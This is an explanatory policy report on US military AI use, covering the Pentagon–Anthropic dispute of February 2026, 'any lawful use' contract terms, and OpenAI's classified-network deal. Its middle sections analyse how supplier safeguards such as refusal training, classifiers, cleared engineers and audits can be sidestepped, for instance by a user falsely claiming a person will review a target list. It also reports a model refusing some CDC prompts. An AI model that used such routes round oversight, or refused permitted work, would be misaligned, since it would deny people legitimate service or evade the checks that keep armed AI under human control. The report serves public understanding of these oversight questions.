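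Ranking targets was not on the prohibited list, but much of it probably fell into a second category, "high-impact" uses. This category covered AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions that could create significant risks to safety or human rights. The framework presumed a use was high-impact if it classified a person as a suspected terrorist to inform action that could affect that person's safety, which is close to what Lavender reportedly did.

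Before using high-impact AI, agencies had to test it in realistic conditions, assess its data quality, train its operators, and have a process for reducing automation bias. These requirements mattered most for decision-support software, because the framework left autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any requirement for a year at a time, for example if it would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

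Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to start following these practices. President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its guidance in June 2026, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The duty to guard against overreliance therefore still applied on paper in February 2026, when some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. The framework did not prevent that expectation, though the Pentagon could have waived the relevant duties.

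### From pilot contracts to "any lawful use"

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million on each. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps. The office added that staff could already use recent models through existing platforms, including the Maven Smart System.

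On 9 December, Defense Secretary Hegseth widened access by launching GenAI.mil, a platform for all military personnel. Arroyo (2025) reports in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that it started with Google's Gemini and handled sensitive but unclassified information, for tasks such as research and writing documents. Annett and Giordano note in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Hegseth also announced plans to put xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks.

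Negotiations to add Claude to GenAI.mil had begun that autumn. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its use restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, which led to the public dispute of February 2026.

Hegseth soon made the same demand of every supplier. He set out his AI strategy in one of three memoranda dated 9 January 2026 and followed them with a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Department of War, 2026). It also required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

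The case for this rule is serious, because elected officials and commanders answer for how the United States fights, and they can hardly plan an operation around a tool if its supplier might object to the mission. But "lawful" excludes less than it seems to, because no US statute or treaty described so far requires a person to approve each target, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. A supplier that accepts the clause therefore accepts whatever degree of human oversight the Pentagon chooses, within the law of war.

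The strategy also called for the Pentagon to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a "primary procurement criterion". One project, Agent Network, would develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably a model does what people intend.

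A new "Barrier Removal Board" could waive requirements not set by statute, and the memo listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove. Read literally, the memo could let the board waive the testing rules in Directive 3000.09. But it doesn't mention the directive, and it is unclear whether Hegseth meant the board to have that power.

### Running a model behind the wall

Prompts to a public chatbot go to servers that the supplier runs or rents, where the supplier can change the model at any time. For classified use, a host installs a copy of the model on computers inside the classified network, and the prompts and answers stay there.

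The host, the model and the supplier each need a different approval. The Pentagon rates cloud systems by "Impact Level". Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, and Claude received authorisation for them in June 2025. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* explains that Level 6 covers information up to "secret", one step below top secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency had accredited Palantir's Level 6 environment, which ran on Amazon's cloud. Neowin's *Anthropic's Claude AI models now available for US defense agencies* reports that agencies could run Claude there through SageMaker, Amazon's service for hosting models. After 18 months of vetting, Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects.

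That clearance did not let Anthropic read its customers' prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores.

Anthropic also cannot intervene from outside. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said in a March 2026 court declaration that the company had never been able to stop Claude, alter it or shut off access during military operations (quoted in AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that a later filing also denied that any "kill switch" existed. The government had argued that Anthropic kept a back door, but the California court found that the government had since backed away from this claim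 and that Anthropic's lack of access was undisputed. A federal appeals court ruled for the government in a parallel case that September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Suppliers cannot directly update a model on a classified network. The supplier delivers a new version, which the Pentagon has an opportunity to test before putting it into use. If the supplier discovers a dangerous fault, the old version keeps running until someone with access to the network replaces it. Changing suppliers takes longer. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) cites sources who said it could be three months or more before the military again had a tool as powerful as Anthropic's on its classified networks.

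Hegseth's 30-day target would get corrections to users sooner, but testers would have less time to find out how each new version behaves differently and would have to do so more often. A model that handles a certain kind of targeting report well in one version may not do so in the next.

### What a supplier can enforce without seeing the mission

Suppose a Pentagon office sends a model a list of 40 sites, with an intelligence summary for each, and asks it to rank them by military value. The model could receive the same prompt and give the same ranking in two different arrangements. If a targeting officer reads the ranking, checks the evidence and decides what to strike, the model is providing decision support. If software instead sends the top ten sites straight to armed drones, which attack them, the arrangement is almost certainly an autonomous weapon system, and Anthropic's terms would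 forbid it.

Of the usual safeguards, only contract text can state this difference precisely. For example, the supplier can require that a person review every target before an attack. But the wording does not reveal breaches, and the California court called Anthropic's restrictions on Pentagon work "purely contractual". Such restrictions work mainly when the customer's own lawyers stop a project because of them. Otherwise the supplier has to learn of a prohibited use from a leak, a news report or a customer who asks permission first, and can then complain, sue or decline to renew.

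Suppliers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. Unlike a contract, this training goes with the model onto the classified network. The model could then refuse a user who openly asks for help with attacks that no person will review. It can't distinguish between the two arrangements in the example, because the prompts are the same, and a user could claim that an officer will check the list even if none will. Training the model to refuse all target ranking would block the permitted use as well as the forbidden one. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder version of this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic and its partners had to adjust the service for the agency's work.

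A model could make a better-informed refusal if it worked as an agent. If it had to call a tool named "launch" itself, its instructions might show that a human step was missing. The customer's engineers could hide that omission again by having the model only return a list, which other software then passes to the drones.

Automated filters are separate programs that score prompts or answers for signs of misuse. On the commercial version of Claude they can sometimes intervene in real time, but the Claude Gov monitor only records scores and cannot block anything. Even a filter that could intervene would have trouble with the ranking request. Suppose the office sends 10,000 such requests a month and nobody reviews the answers to 100 of them. A filter that reads only the text will flag reviewed and unreviewed requests at the same rate. At a rate of 5%, it would flag 500 requests, of which about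 five would be unreviewed, the same 1% share as in a random sample.

The timing of requests might help show whether anyone reviews the answers. A request every two seconds through the night suggests that no one is reading them, although the software may be saving them for an officer to review in the morning. If a filter based on timing caught 80 of the 100 unreviewed cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 9,900, it would produce 80 correct flags and 495 false ones, so about one flag in seven would be correct. Someone with access to the network would have to investigate all 575.

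Cleared supplier staff could do that. An engineer who works alongside the office can see where the software sends the list and can ask the targeting officer what happens next. This is the most likely of these safeguards to expose the second arrangement before an attack. It depends on the Pentagon admitting the engineer to the right programme, since a clearance alone does not give access to every project. The engineer may also be unable to describe a classified problem to colleagues at the company who lack clearance, including those who decide whether to object.

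Finally, an audit compares records after the event. The model's log would show only that it had ranked 40 sites. To find out whether a person reviewed them, an auditor needs the approval records from the rest of the targeting system, including who opened each file, for how long, and how often they rejected a target. These records could also reveal cursory approvals, like the 20-second checks in Gaza that officers described.

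The October 2024 framework relied on audits of this general kind. It required yearly inventories of high-impact uses, continued monitoring, and officials who would report misuse to agency leaders. The government was checking itself, however, and the framework gave suppliers no right to the results. A supplier would have to negotiate that right in its contract. If the same contract allowed any lawful use, an auditor could find that nobody had reviewed the ten targets, and that would not necessarily be a breach.

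## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, February and March 2026

Anthropic's two remaining limits on the military use of Claude existed only as contract wording, which the Pentagon wanted removed, although its spokesman had said it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic wanted to forbid. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

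### From a missile question to an ultimatum

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. His post also made him one of the officials who conduct senior review of autonomous weapons. In early December 2025 he asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's rule on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them.

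Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports that, according to people familiar with the administration, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during a missile attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every contract draft the company proposed would have allowed missile defence.

Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. On 15 January Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that he was not questioning the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

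The talks became more hostile after US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation, not only to prepare for it, but Axios could not establish what Claude did (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). A senior administration official complained that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid, implying that it might disapprove. According to Albergotti, an Anthropic employee had asked Palantir, and an alarmed Palantir executive told the Pentagon.

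Anthropic denied expressing any concern and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. Both accounts could be honest, since an executive may have heard disapproval in an employee's routine question. The raid does not seem to have tested either limit. A source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always complied with the company's usage policy.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, joined by the deputy secretary, the Pentagon's top lawyer and Michael. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses". The court puts the deadline at 5:00 p.m., while the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced 5:01.

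Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier on national-security grounds. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritise defence contracts, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a security risk and the other as essential to national security. A defence official had openly acknowledged this need before the meeting, saying "we need them and we need them now", according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

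The rest happened quickly:

- **25 February:** the Pentagon sent what officials called their best and final offer, according to CBS News' *Pentagon officials sent Anthropic best and final offer*.
- **26 February:** Amodei refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request".
- **27 February, 3:47 p.m.:** Trump, posting 74 minutes before the deadline, ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out.
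- **A little over an hour later:** Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it.
- **4 March:** Anthropic received two formal letters dated 3 March, each citing a different statute, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) records.
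- **5 March:** the Pentagon announced that the designation was "effective immediately".
- **9 March:** Anthropic sued.

The two sides kept negotiating even as the announcements came out. A source told Axios that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth posted. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon continued to pursue a contract immediately after acting against the company, and had written "we are very close here", although Fortune (2026) wrote that the formal notice appeared to rule out further talks. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition.

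### What Anthropic wanted to forbid, and why

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the exact limits. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be part of "mass domestic surveillance" or "fully autonomous weapons", which Amodei defined as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets".

Amodei wanted the first limit to protect rights. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine millions of records that may each reveal little into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Amodei thought the law had not caught up with this. Anthropic also had a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

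Anthropic set the second limit mainly because current models are unreliable. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, told CBS News that an autonomous weapon might shoot a civilian or a friendly soldier, and that models have a "basic unpredictability" nobody has solved (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He was "not categorically against" such weapons and thought the United States might need them if its adversaries built them. He had offered to develop prototypes with the Pentagon in a controlled setting, but he said officials weren't interested unless they could do whatever they wanted from the start.

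In its complaint, reposted by the blog Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026), Anthropic adds that it had never tested Claude for either use. It therefore had no measured error rate for autonomous attacks and could argue only that nobody should let an untested model choose targets. The Pentagon officially agreed that testing was necessary, since its own directive requires realistic tests of every autonomous weapon, but the two sides disagreed over who would decide whether the model had passed.

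Amodei also raised a concern that better test results would not resolve, which was that one person or a small group could control 10 million drones. Human soldiers work within a chain of accountability that assumes people use common sense, and he wanted a discussion about "who is holding the button and who can say no". More reliable drones could make this problem worse, because they would carry out a bad order without fail.

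The weapons limit still allowed many military uses. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. Claude could rank targets for an officer to approve, and the terms as he described them included no minimum review time or requirements for what evidence the officer must see. The 20-second approvals that Israeli officers described would arguably be allowed, since a human was still in the loop.

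It is less clear how the limit applied to operator-supervised weapons. These weapons select and engage targets automatically, but they do not take the operator out of the loop "entirely". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, described the limit as covering operations "without a human-enabled off switch", which suggests that operator-supervised weapons would be allowed. Amodei elsewhere described the forbidden weapons as firing "without any human involvement". Read literally, that would forbid almost nothing, because somebody always launches the weapon.

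### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument was about who should have authority over military policy. In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, Michael said that one private company could not hold "the rules and the policies of the United States military". Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can remove Amodei. Pentagon officials also thought that "mass surveillance" and "autonomous weaponry" had many grey areas, and that arguing each case with a supplier was unworkable.

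Amodei accepted part of this. He agreed that the military makes military decisions, and said his limits concerned "high-level usage areas", not operations. The distinction is sound in ordinary cases but weak in borderline ones. For example, the supplier and the commander could disagree about whether a drone swarm is still attacking the group the commander selected, because that can depend on what happens during the mission.

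A CBS interviewer pointed out to Amodei that Boeing does not tell the armed forces what to do with its aircraft. Amodei replied that generals understand aircraft, whereas AI is new and changes fast. Aircraft makers do set limits on speed and load, and the restriction Anthropic bases on reliability is similar. Its surveillance rule is different, because the company would object even if Claude did the job perfectly. Amodei's other reply, that a private company may choose what to sell and the Pentagon may buy elsewhere, is a better defence of that rule.

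Michael's second argument was that a supplier's limits could hamper the armed forces in combat. CBS News reported that he told an event in February that they might grow used to a model and then find themselves "prevented from using it" in an emergency. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* summarises examples he gave on a podcast in March. In one, the United States might have 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator might be unable to identify it by eye. In another, a laser might have to shoot down drones while the soldiers on a base slept.

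Michael himself said that Anthropic had agreed to exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm. The Pentagon's own directive would exempt the laser from senior review if an operator supervised it and it fired only at drones. So the limits would not have led to deaths in these cases. Michael argued more persuasively that he could not predict every use for the next 20 years, and that each new need would require another negotiation. The negotiations over these two limits had already taken months.

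A contract can't stop a launch, since a commander facing a missile is very unlikely to wait for legal advice. The practical risk is that Pentagon lawyers might stop a unit during development from building a system around a forbidden use, leaving the unit without that system when it needs it. If Anthropic accepted "all lawful purposes", that would not by itself change Claude's training, so the Pentagon would still have to test for refusals.

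Parnell said the Pentagon had "no interest" in either use, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain 'risk'*. Officials argued that law already barred mass surveillance of Americans and that policy already restricted autonomous weapons. Michael offered to acknowledge those laws and policies in writing and to give Anthropic a place on the military's AI ethics board. He said that beyond that, "you have to trust your military to do the right thing".

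### What the clause would have changed

In *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (Dorf on Law, 2026), the law professor Michael Dorf asks why anyone would fight over the wording "any lawful purpose" if mass surveillance and autonomous weapons were already unlawful and therefore excluded. He regards mass surveillance as unlawful, and thinks autonomous weapons would currently do so little to limit civilian casualties that using them would probably violate international law.

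Refusing let the Pentagon keep its freedom to change its mind. Michael said that the military had to prepare for what China was doing, and would never promise "in writing to a company" that it could not defend itself. He said on the podcast that he wanted a supplier that would "work with me on autonomous, because someday it'll be real". These remarks are compatible with having no interest in such weapons today, but they make the denial much less reassuring about the future. The Pentagon also had reason to avoid setting a precedent, since other suppliers might have asked for their own limits.

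The Pentagon apparently wanted something sooner on surveillance. The deal Michael offered by phone would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' location, web browsing and financial data bought from brokers, according to a source in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). This account comes from one anonymous source, but Michael also complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people". The Pentagon may not regard this as mass surveillance, but it was Amodei's main example, so both sides could truthfully say they opposed mass surveillance and still disagree about what Claude would do.

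Anthropic's clause would have mattered because existing rules, at least for weapons, are not both firm and complete. Even if the Pentagon acknowledged Directive 3000.09 in writing, it could probably still waive senior review or rewrite the directive. Amodei said the compromise text also contained phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate", which would have left the decision with the Pentagon.

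The practical difference between the two sets of terms is easiest to see in particular uses:

| Use of Claude | Anthropic's terms | "All lawful purposes" |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking targets that an officer then approves | Allowed | Allowed |
| Automated defence against incoming missiles | Allowed, according to Anthropic | Allowed |
| Choosing targets for attack drones with no person approving them | Forbidden | Allowed if the attacks comply with the law of war; Pentagon policy would normally require senior review |
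| Analysing bought location data on Americans in bulk | Forbidden | Allowed if, as Amodei says, current law permits it |

If the Pentagon dropped senior review next year, its own wording would let it connect Claude to the drones in the third row without asking anyone outside the government. Under Anthropic's wording, it would first have to renegotiate, change suppliers or break the contract. Even if Dorf is right that such attacks would be illegal, the Pentagon's lawyers would be the first to decide that. Under Anthropic's clause, they would have a simpler question to answer, which is whether a person was choosing the targets.

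This protection was weak because Anthropic could not see a breach. Amodei also said that, to the company's knowledge, nobody in the field had ever run into either limit. If so, the limits had not hindered the Pentagon or visibly prevented any use of the technology. They mattered to both sides because they could restrict what officials might want to do later.

Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had leaked the talks to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over consumers who disliked Trump, and that it had focused on these two issues because they were the most frightening. The publicity may well have helped Anthropic, but the company had already given up most of its other restrictions, so these were the main ones left to argue about.

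### Reactions in Congress, the industry and civil society

Some of Anthropic's defenders supported its limits, while others mainly objected to the punishment. Senator Chris Coons did both, calling the limits "commonsense policies" and comparing the designation to Xi Jinping's treatment of Chinese companies (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, 2026). Senior members of the Senate Armed Services Committee had written to the Pentagon that day urging it to settle. Senator Angus King, an independent on the same committee, wanted more constraints on military and domestic security uses of AI, which he said could turn the country into "a police state" (Semafor's *Debatable*).

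Lawfare, a national security law publication, argued that the negotiation should not have been happening, because Congress should set such rules. Amodei agreed that Congress should set them in the long term and said a private company and the Pentagon should not be settling the matter between themselves. He defended his limits as a stopgap until Congress acted.

Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a petition within a day of Amodei's refusal, asking their own companies to take the same position. They accused the Pentagon of trying to "divide each company" (Fortune, 2026). In March, dozens of researchers from the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, told the court that current AI could not "safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. Support from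 competitors' staff matters because Anthropic had relied on its own judgment of its model, although Google also owns a stake in Anthropic.

Industry leaders were less united. Elon Musk of xAI and Alex Karp of Palantir appeared to side with the Pentagon. OpenAI reportedly shared Anthropic's limits but reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that week.

Amodei said serving officers had told him losing Claude would set them back six to 12 months or more. He had an obvious interest in repeating this, but a defence official also told Axios that removing Claude would be a "huge pain in the ass". Both remarks are about Claude's usefulness and don't show that the officers agreed with its limits.

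Civil-liberties groups with different politics backed Anthropic in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and the libertarian Cato Institute supported the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in June.

The Institute for Human Rights and Business supported Anthropic's caution but wanted the company to go further. In *Anthropic's line in the sand*, the institute points to reports that the military used Anthropic's technology in the war with Iran, says legal scholars consider that war illegal, and calls on the company to align its policies with international law. Anthropic's two limits don't address that objection, because they would let Claude support any war as long as people approved the targets.

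The limits also fall short of what campaigners for meaningful human control want. Article 36 wanted the person who starts an attack to know why each object was identified as a target, while Anthropic's terms required only that a person remain involved. Human Rights Watch wants a permanent ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but Amodei was prepared to supply such weapons once the models were reliable and someone had decided who would oversee them.

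## The OpenAI agreement and the classified-network contracts that followed

On 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused, but said it had kept both of Anthropic's limits and added a third. This claim is hard to check because OpenAI has described its limits in three ways that don't match.

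### Three descriptions of the limits

Altman announced two principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force". The day after the agreement, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed three "red lines" that barred the Pentagon from using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

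The same page reproduced part of the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes, subject to conditions. One condition is that the model "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The contract also cites Directive 3000.09 by date (25 January 2023) for the rule that AI in weapons must undergo rigorous testing in realistic conditions.

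The three texts give different answers for the same use:

| Use of an OpenAI model | Altman's principle | Red line | Contract clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking targets that an officer then approves | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Choosing targets for attack drones, after senior officials approve the system | Allowed if someone answers for the attacks | Forbidden | Apparently allowed |
| Choosing targets for attack drones, without the senior review that policy requires | Allowed if someone answers for the attacks | Forbidden | Forbidden only on a generous reading of "human control" |

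OpenAI has continued to describe its contract in terms of the red line. In a July statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it said its contracts allowed no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". A spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept much the same in September. The clause OpenAI published is conditional, so either an unpublished part of the contract is stricter or these statements overstate the restriction.

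### What the weapons clause forbids

The clause applies only where some rule requires human control, and such a rule is hard to find. No law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth (Warren (2026)). Pentagon policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Pentagon has long distinguished judgment from control. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue, in line with years of American diplomacy, that no policy requires human control over an autonomous weapon and that the clause never applies to one.

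The word "independently" creates a second loophole. Because someone always launches the weapon, the Pentagon could say the model was following a person's instructions.

However, the two parties are unlikely to have written a clause that does nothing. Since the same paragraph cites the directive, "human control" may be loose wording for whatever human role the directive requires. On this reading, the Pentagon could not connect an OpenAI model to a weapon that breaks the directive's design rule or has skipped a required senior review. That would add a little to existing policy, because breaching the directive would also breach the contract, and OpenAI says it could then terminate the contract.

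Neither reading stops the Pentagon from using the model in an autonomous weapon that senior officials have approved. Anthropic's wording would have forbidden that use even with their approval. The part of OpenAI's clause on other high-stakes decisions is limited in a similar way, since it covers only those that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker".

Several lawyers reached similar conclusions within days. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who said the only real restriction beyond obeying the law was that the Pentagon had to follow its own policy, which it could change whenever it wanted. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department attorney, increasingly doubted that the terms substantively restricted the Pentagon. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called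 most of the wording after "all lawful use" little more than "window dressing", and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed.

### Whether the contract fixes the policy of 2023

OpenAI said the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to keep to those standards even if it later relaxed them. When a user of X asked which words in the contract required this, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, pointed to the clauses above. She said OpenAI had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

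The published wording doesn't express that intention very well. The phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy" has no date. The only date is in the sentence on testing, which Howard and Versweyveld read as a description of the current directive rather than a promise to follow it. That reading may be too strict, because a contract that says AI "must undergo" testing under a dated document could reasonably bind the Pentagon to that standard. But it would then lock in only the testing rule. The published clauses don't mention senior review or repeat the directive's requirement on human judgment.

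Howard and Versweyveld also rely on a line of Supreme Court cases to conclude that "lawful purposes" means whatever is lawful when the Pentagon uses the model. In one, a railway gave an injured couple free lifetime passes in 1871, Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the court held in 1911 that the couple could not enforce the agreement. This reading of "lawful" is probably right, but the case doesn't show that OpenAI could not have secured a fixed standard. The railway could not keep its promise because a later law prohibited it. OpenAI instead faces the risk that the Pentagon will later permit what it now restricts, and a customer can promise to be stricter than the law requires, as the Pentagon did in its earlier contract with Anthropic.

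A 1996 case about savings banks is a closer comparison. The banks' contracts required them to comply with all applicable statutes and regulations, and the court took this to include future ones. The government could still change the rules, although it might owe damages. Lawyers who want to tie a contract to the law on a particular date normally add a "freezing clause" that says so. Howard and Versweyveld find no such clause in the published text, which seems to me the strongest part of their argument.

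The difference matters once the Pentagon revises the directive. If a new version dropped senior review, OpenAI's reading would still let the company object to the Pentagon putting its model into an unreviewed weapon, but the ordinary reading would not. If a new version instead expressly required human control, the ordinary reading would give the weapons clause practical effect, while OpenAI's reading would tie the contract to the weaker 2023 text.

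### Weapons directed from a data centre

OpenAI relies more on where its models run than on the clause. It provides them only through the cloud, on servers in data centres, not on "edge" devices such as a computer inside a drone. It argues that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the agreement itself limits the models to "cloud networks", though the clauses on OpenAI's page don't include that limit.

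The argument is sound for some weapons. A drone that has to find its target after an enemy has jammed its radio cannot reach a data centre, and jamming is a major reason armed forces want autonomy. Delay is also a problem. But the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on where the target-selection software runs.

Suppose the invented radar-hunting munition sends its sensor readings to an OpenAI model through a high-orbit satellite. The signals' round trip takes about half a second, and the model takes, say, five seconds to answer. A munition flying at 50 metres per second covers 275 metres in those 5.5 seconds. The delay hardly matters if the radar stays where it is, because the munition can circle and wait. But an anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres per second would cover 1,650 metres in the same time, so the delay would be far too long for a gun that defends a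 ship at close range.

The cloud limit is therefore much less effective at preventing the use of AI in long searches for targets, which most of the dispute is about, than in last-second defence, which few people object to.

The model could rank targets for other software to pass to armed drones, so it wouldn't need to communicate with a weapon in flight either. Planning of this kind would normally happen on servers, and the drones could have their own recognition software. The Intercept cites a New York Times report from August on fully autonomous drones guided by machine learning on Nvidia chips. A language model in a data centre could assign each drone an area and a type of target without running on the drone.

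OpenAI said it was "confident" that its models could not power autonomous weapons under the deal. Cloud-only deployment supports this claim for weapons that would run the model on board, but for other weapons OpenAI depends on its contract, safety systems and staff.

### OpenAI's safety systems and staff

OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the safeguards it runs around the model, including classifiers to detect forbidden uses. It will not supply models without safety training, and says the arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. This would be an improvement on Anthropic's position, since Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike on the Minab school.

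Like any supplier's filters, OpenAI's classifiers cannot detect whether an officer will read a target list. The published clauses also don't settle what happens if OpenAI's systems block a lawful request. The Pentagon had told Anthropic that no supplier could hold a veto, and a filter that OpenAI alone controls could act as one. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes", so the Pentagon could complain that the filter was withholding something it had paid for.

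The Pentagon sought models with "minimal refusal rates" in a version of its OpenAI contract labelled P00003, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). The government released that version in a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with that label.

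OpenAI says the released text was an early draft whose wording it rejected and the Pentagon agreed to remove. The Pentagon also denies that the phrase is in any active contract, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*. But The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the text was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

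The documents show that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, but they don't show that OpenAI agreed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told reporters that "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none. A milder explanation is that a model that refuses to discuss weapons would be useless for much ordinary military work. The 6 February paper also predates the classified-network agreement of 27 February, so it can't show what OpenAI accepted that day.

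As its last safeguard, OpenAI promises that engineers with security clearances will work alongside the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The contract amendment of 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, partly confirms this by allowing OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the regional commands that run operations. They may well learn things there that no filter could detect, such as where the software sends a list of targets.

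Under the amendment, the main job of the OpenAI staff "in the loop" is to help the military install and use the system. An engineer who spends months making a targeting tool work may be badly placed to report that it has gone beyond what is allowed. "In the loop" also means less here than in the debate on autonomous weapons, because nothing OpenAI has published gives its staff the power to approve or stop a strike.

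The amendment contains a section titled "System Oversight", which could include such powers, but the government blacked out all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI. This is weak evidence about their classified-network deals, because the government had not yet released the equivalent documents.

### The surveillance changes of 2 March

OpenAI changed the surveillance terms within days, after widespread criticism. The original clause barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which suggested that the Pentagon could monitor that information under some constraints. It also did not mention data bought from brokers.

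The wording added on 2 March is much more specific. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also accepts that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

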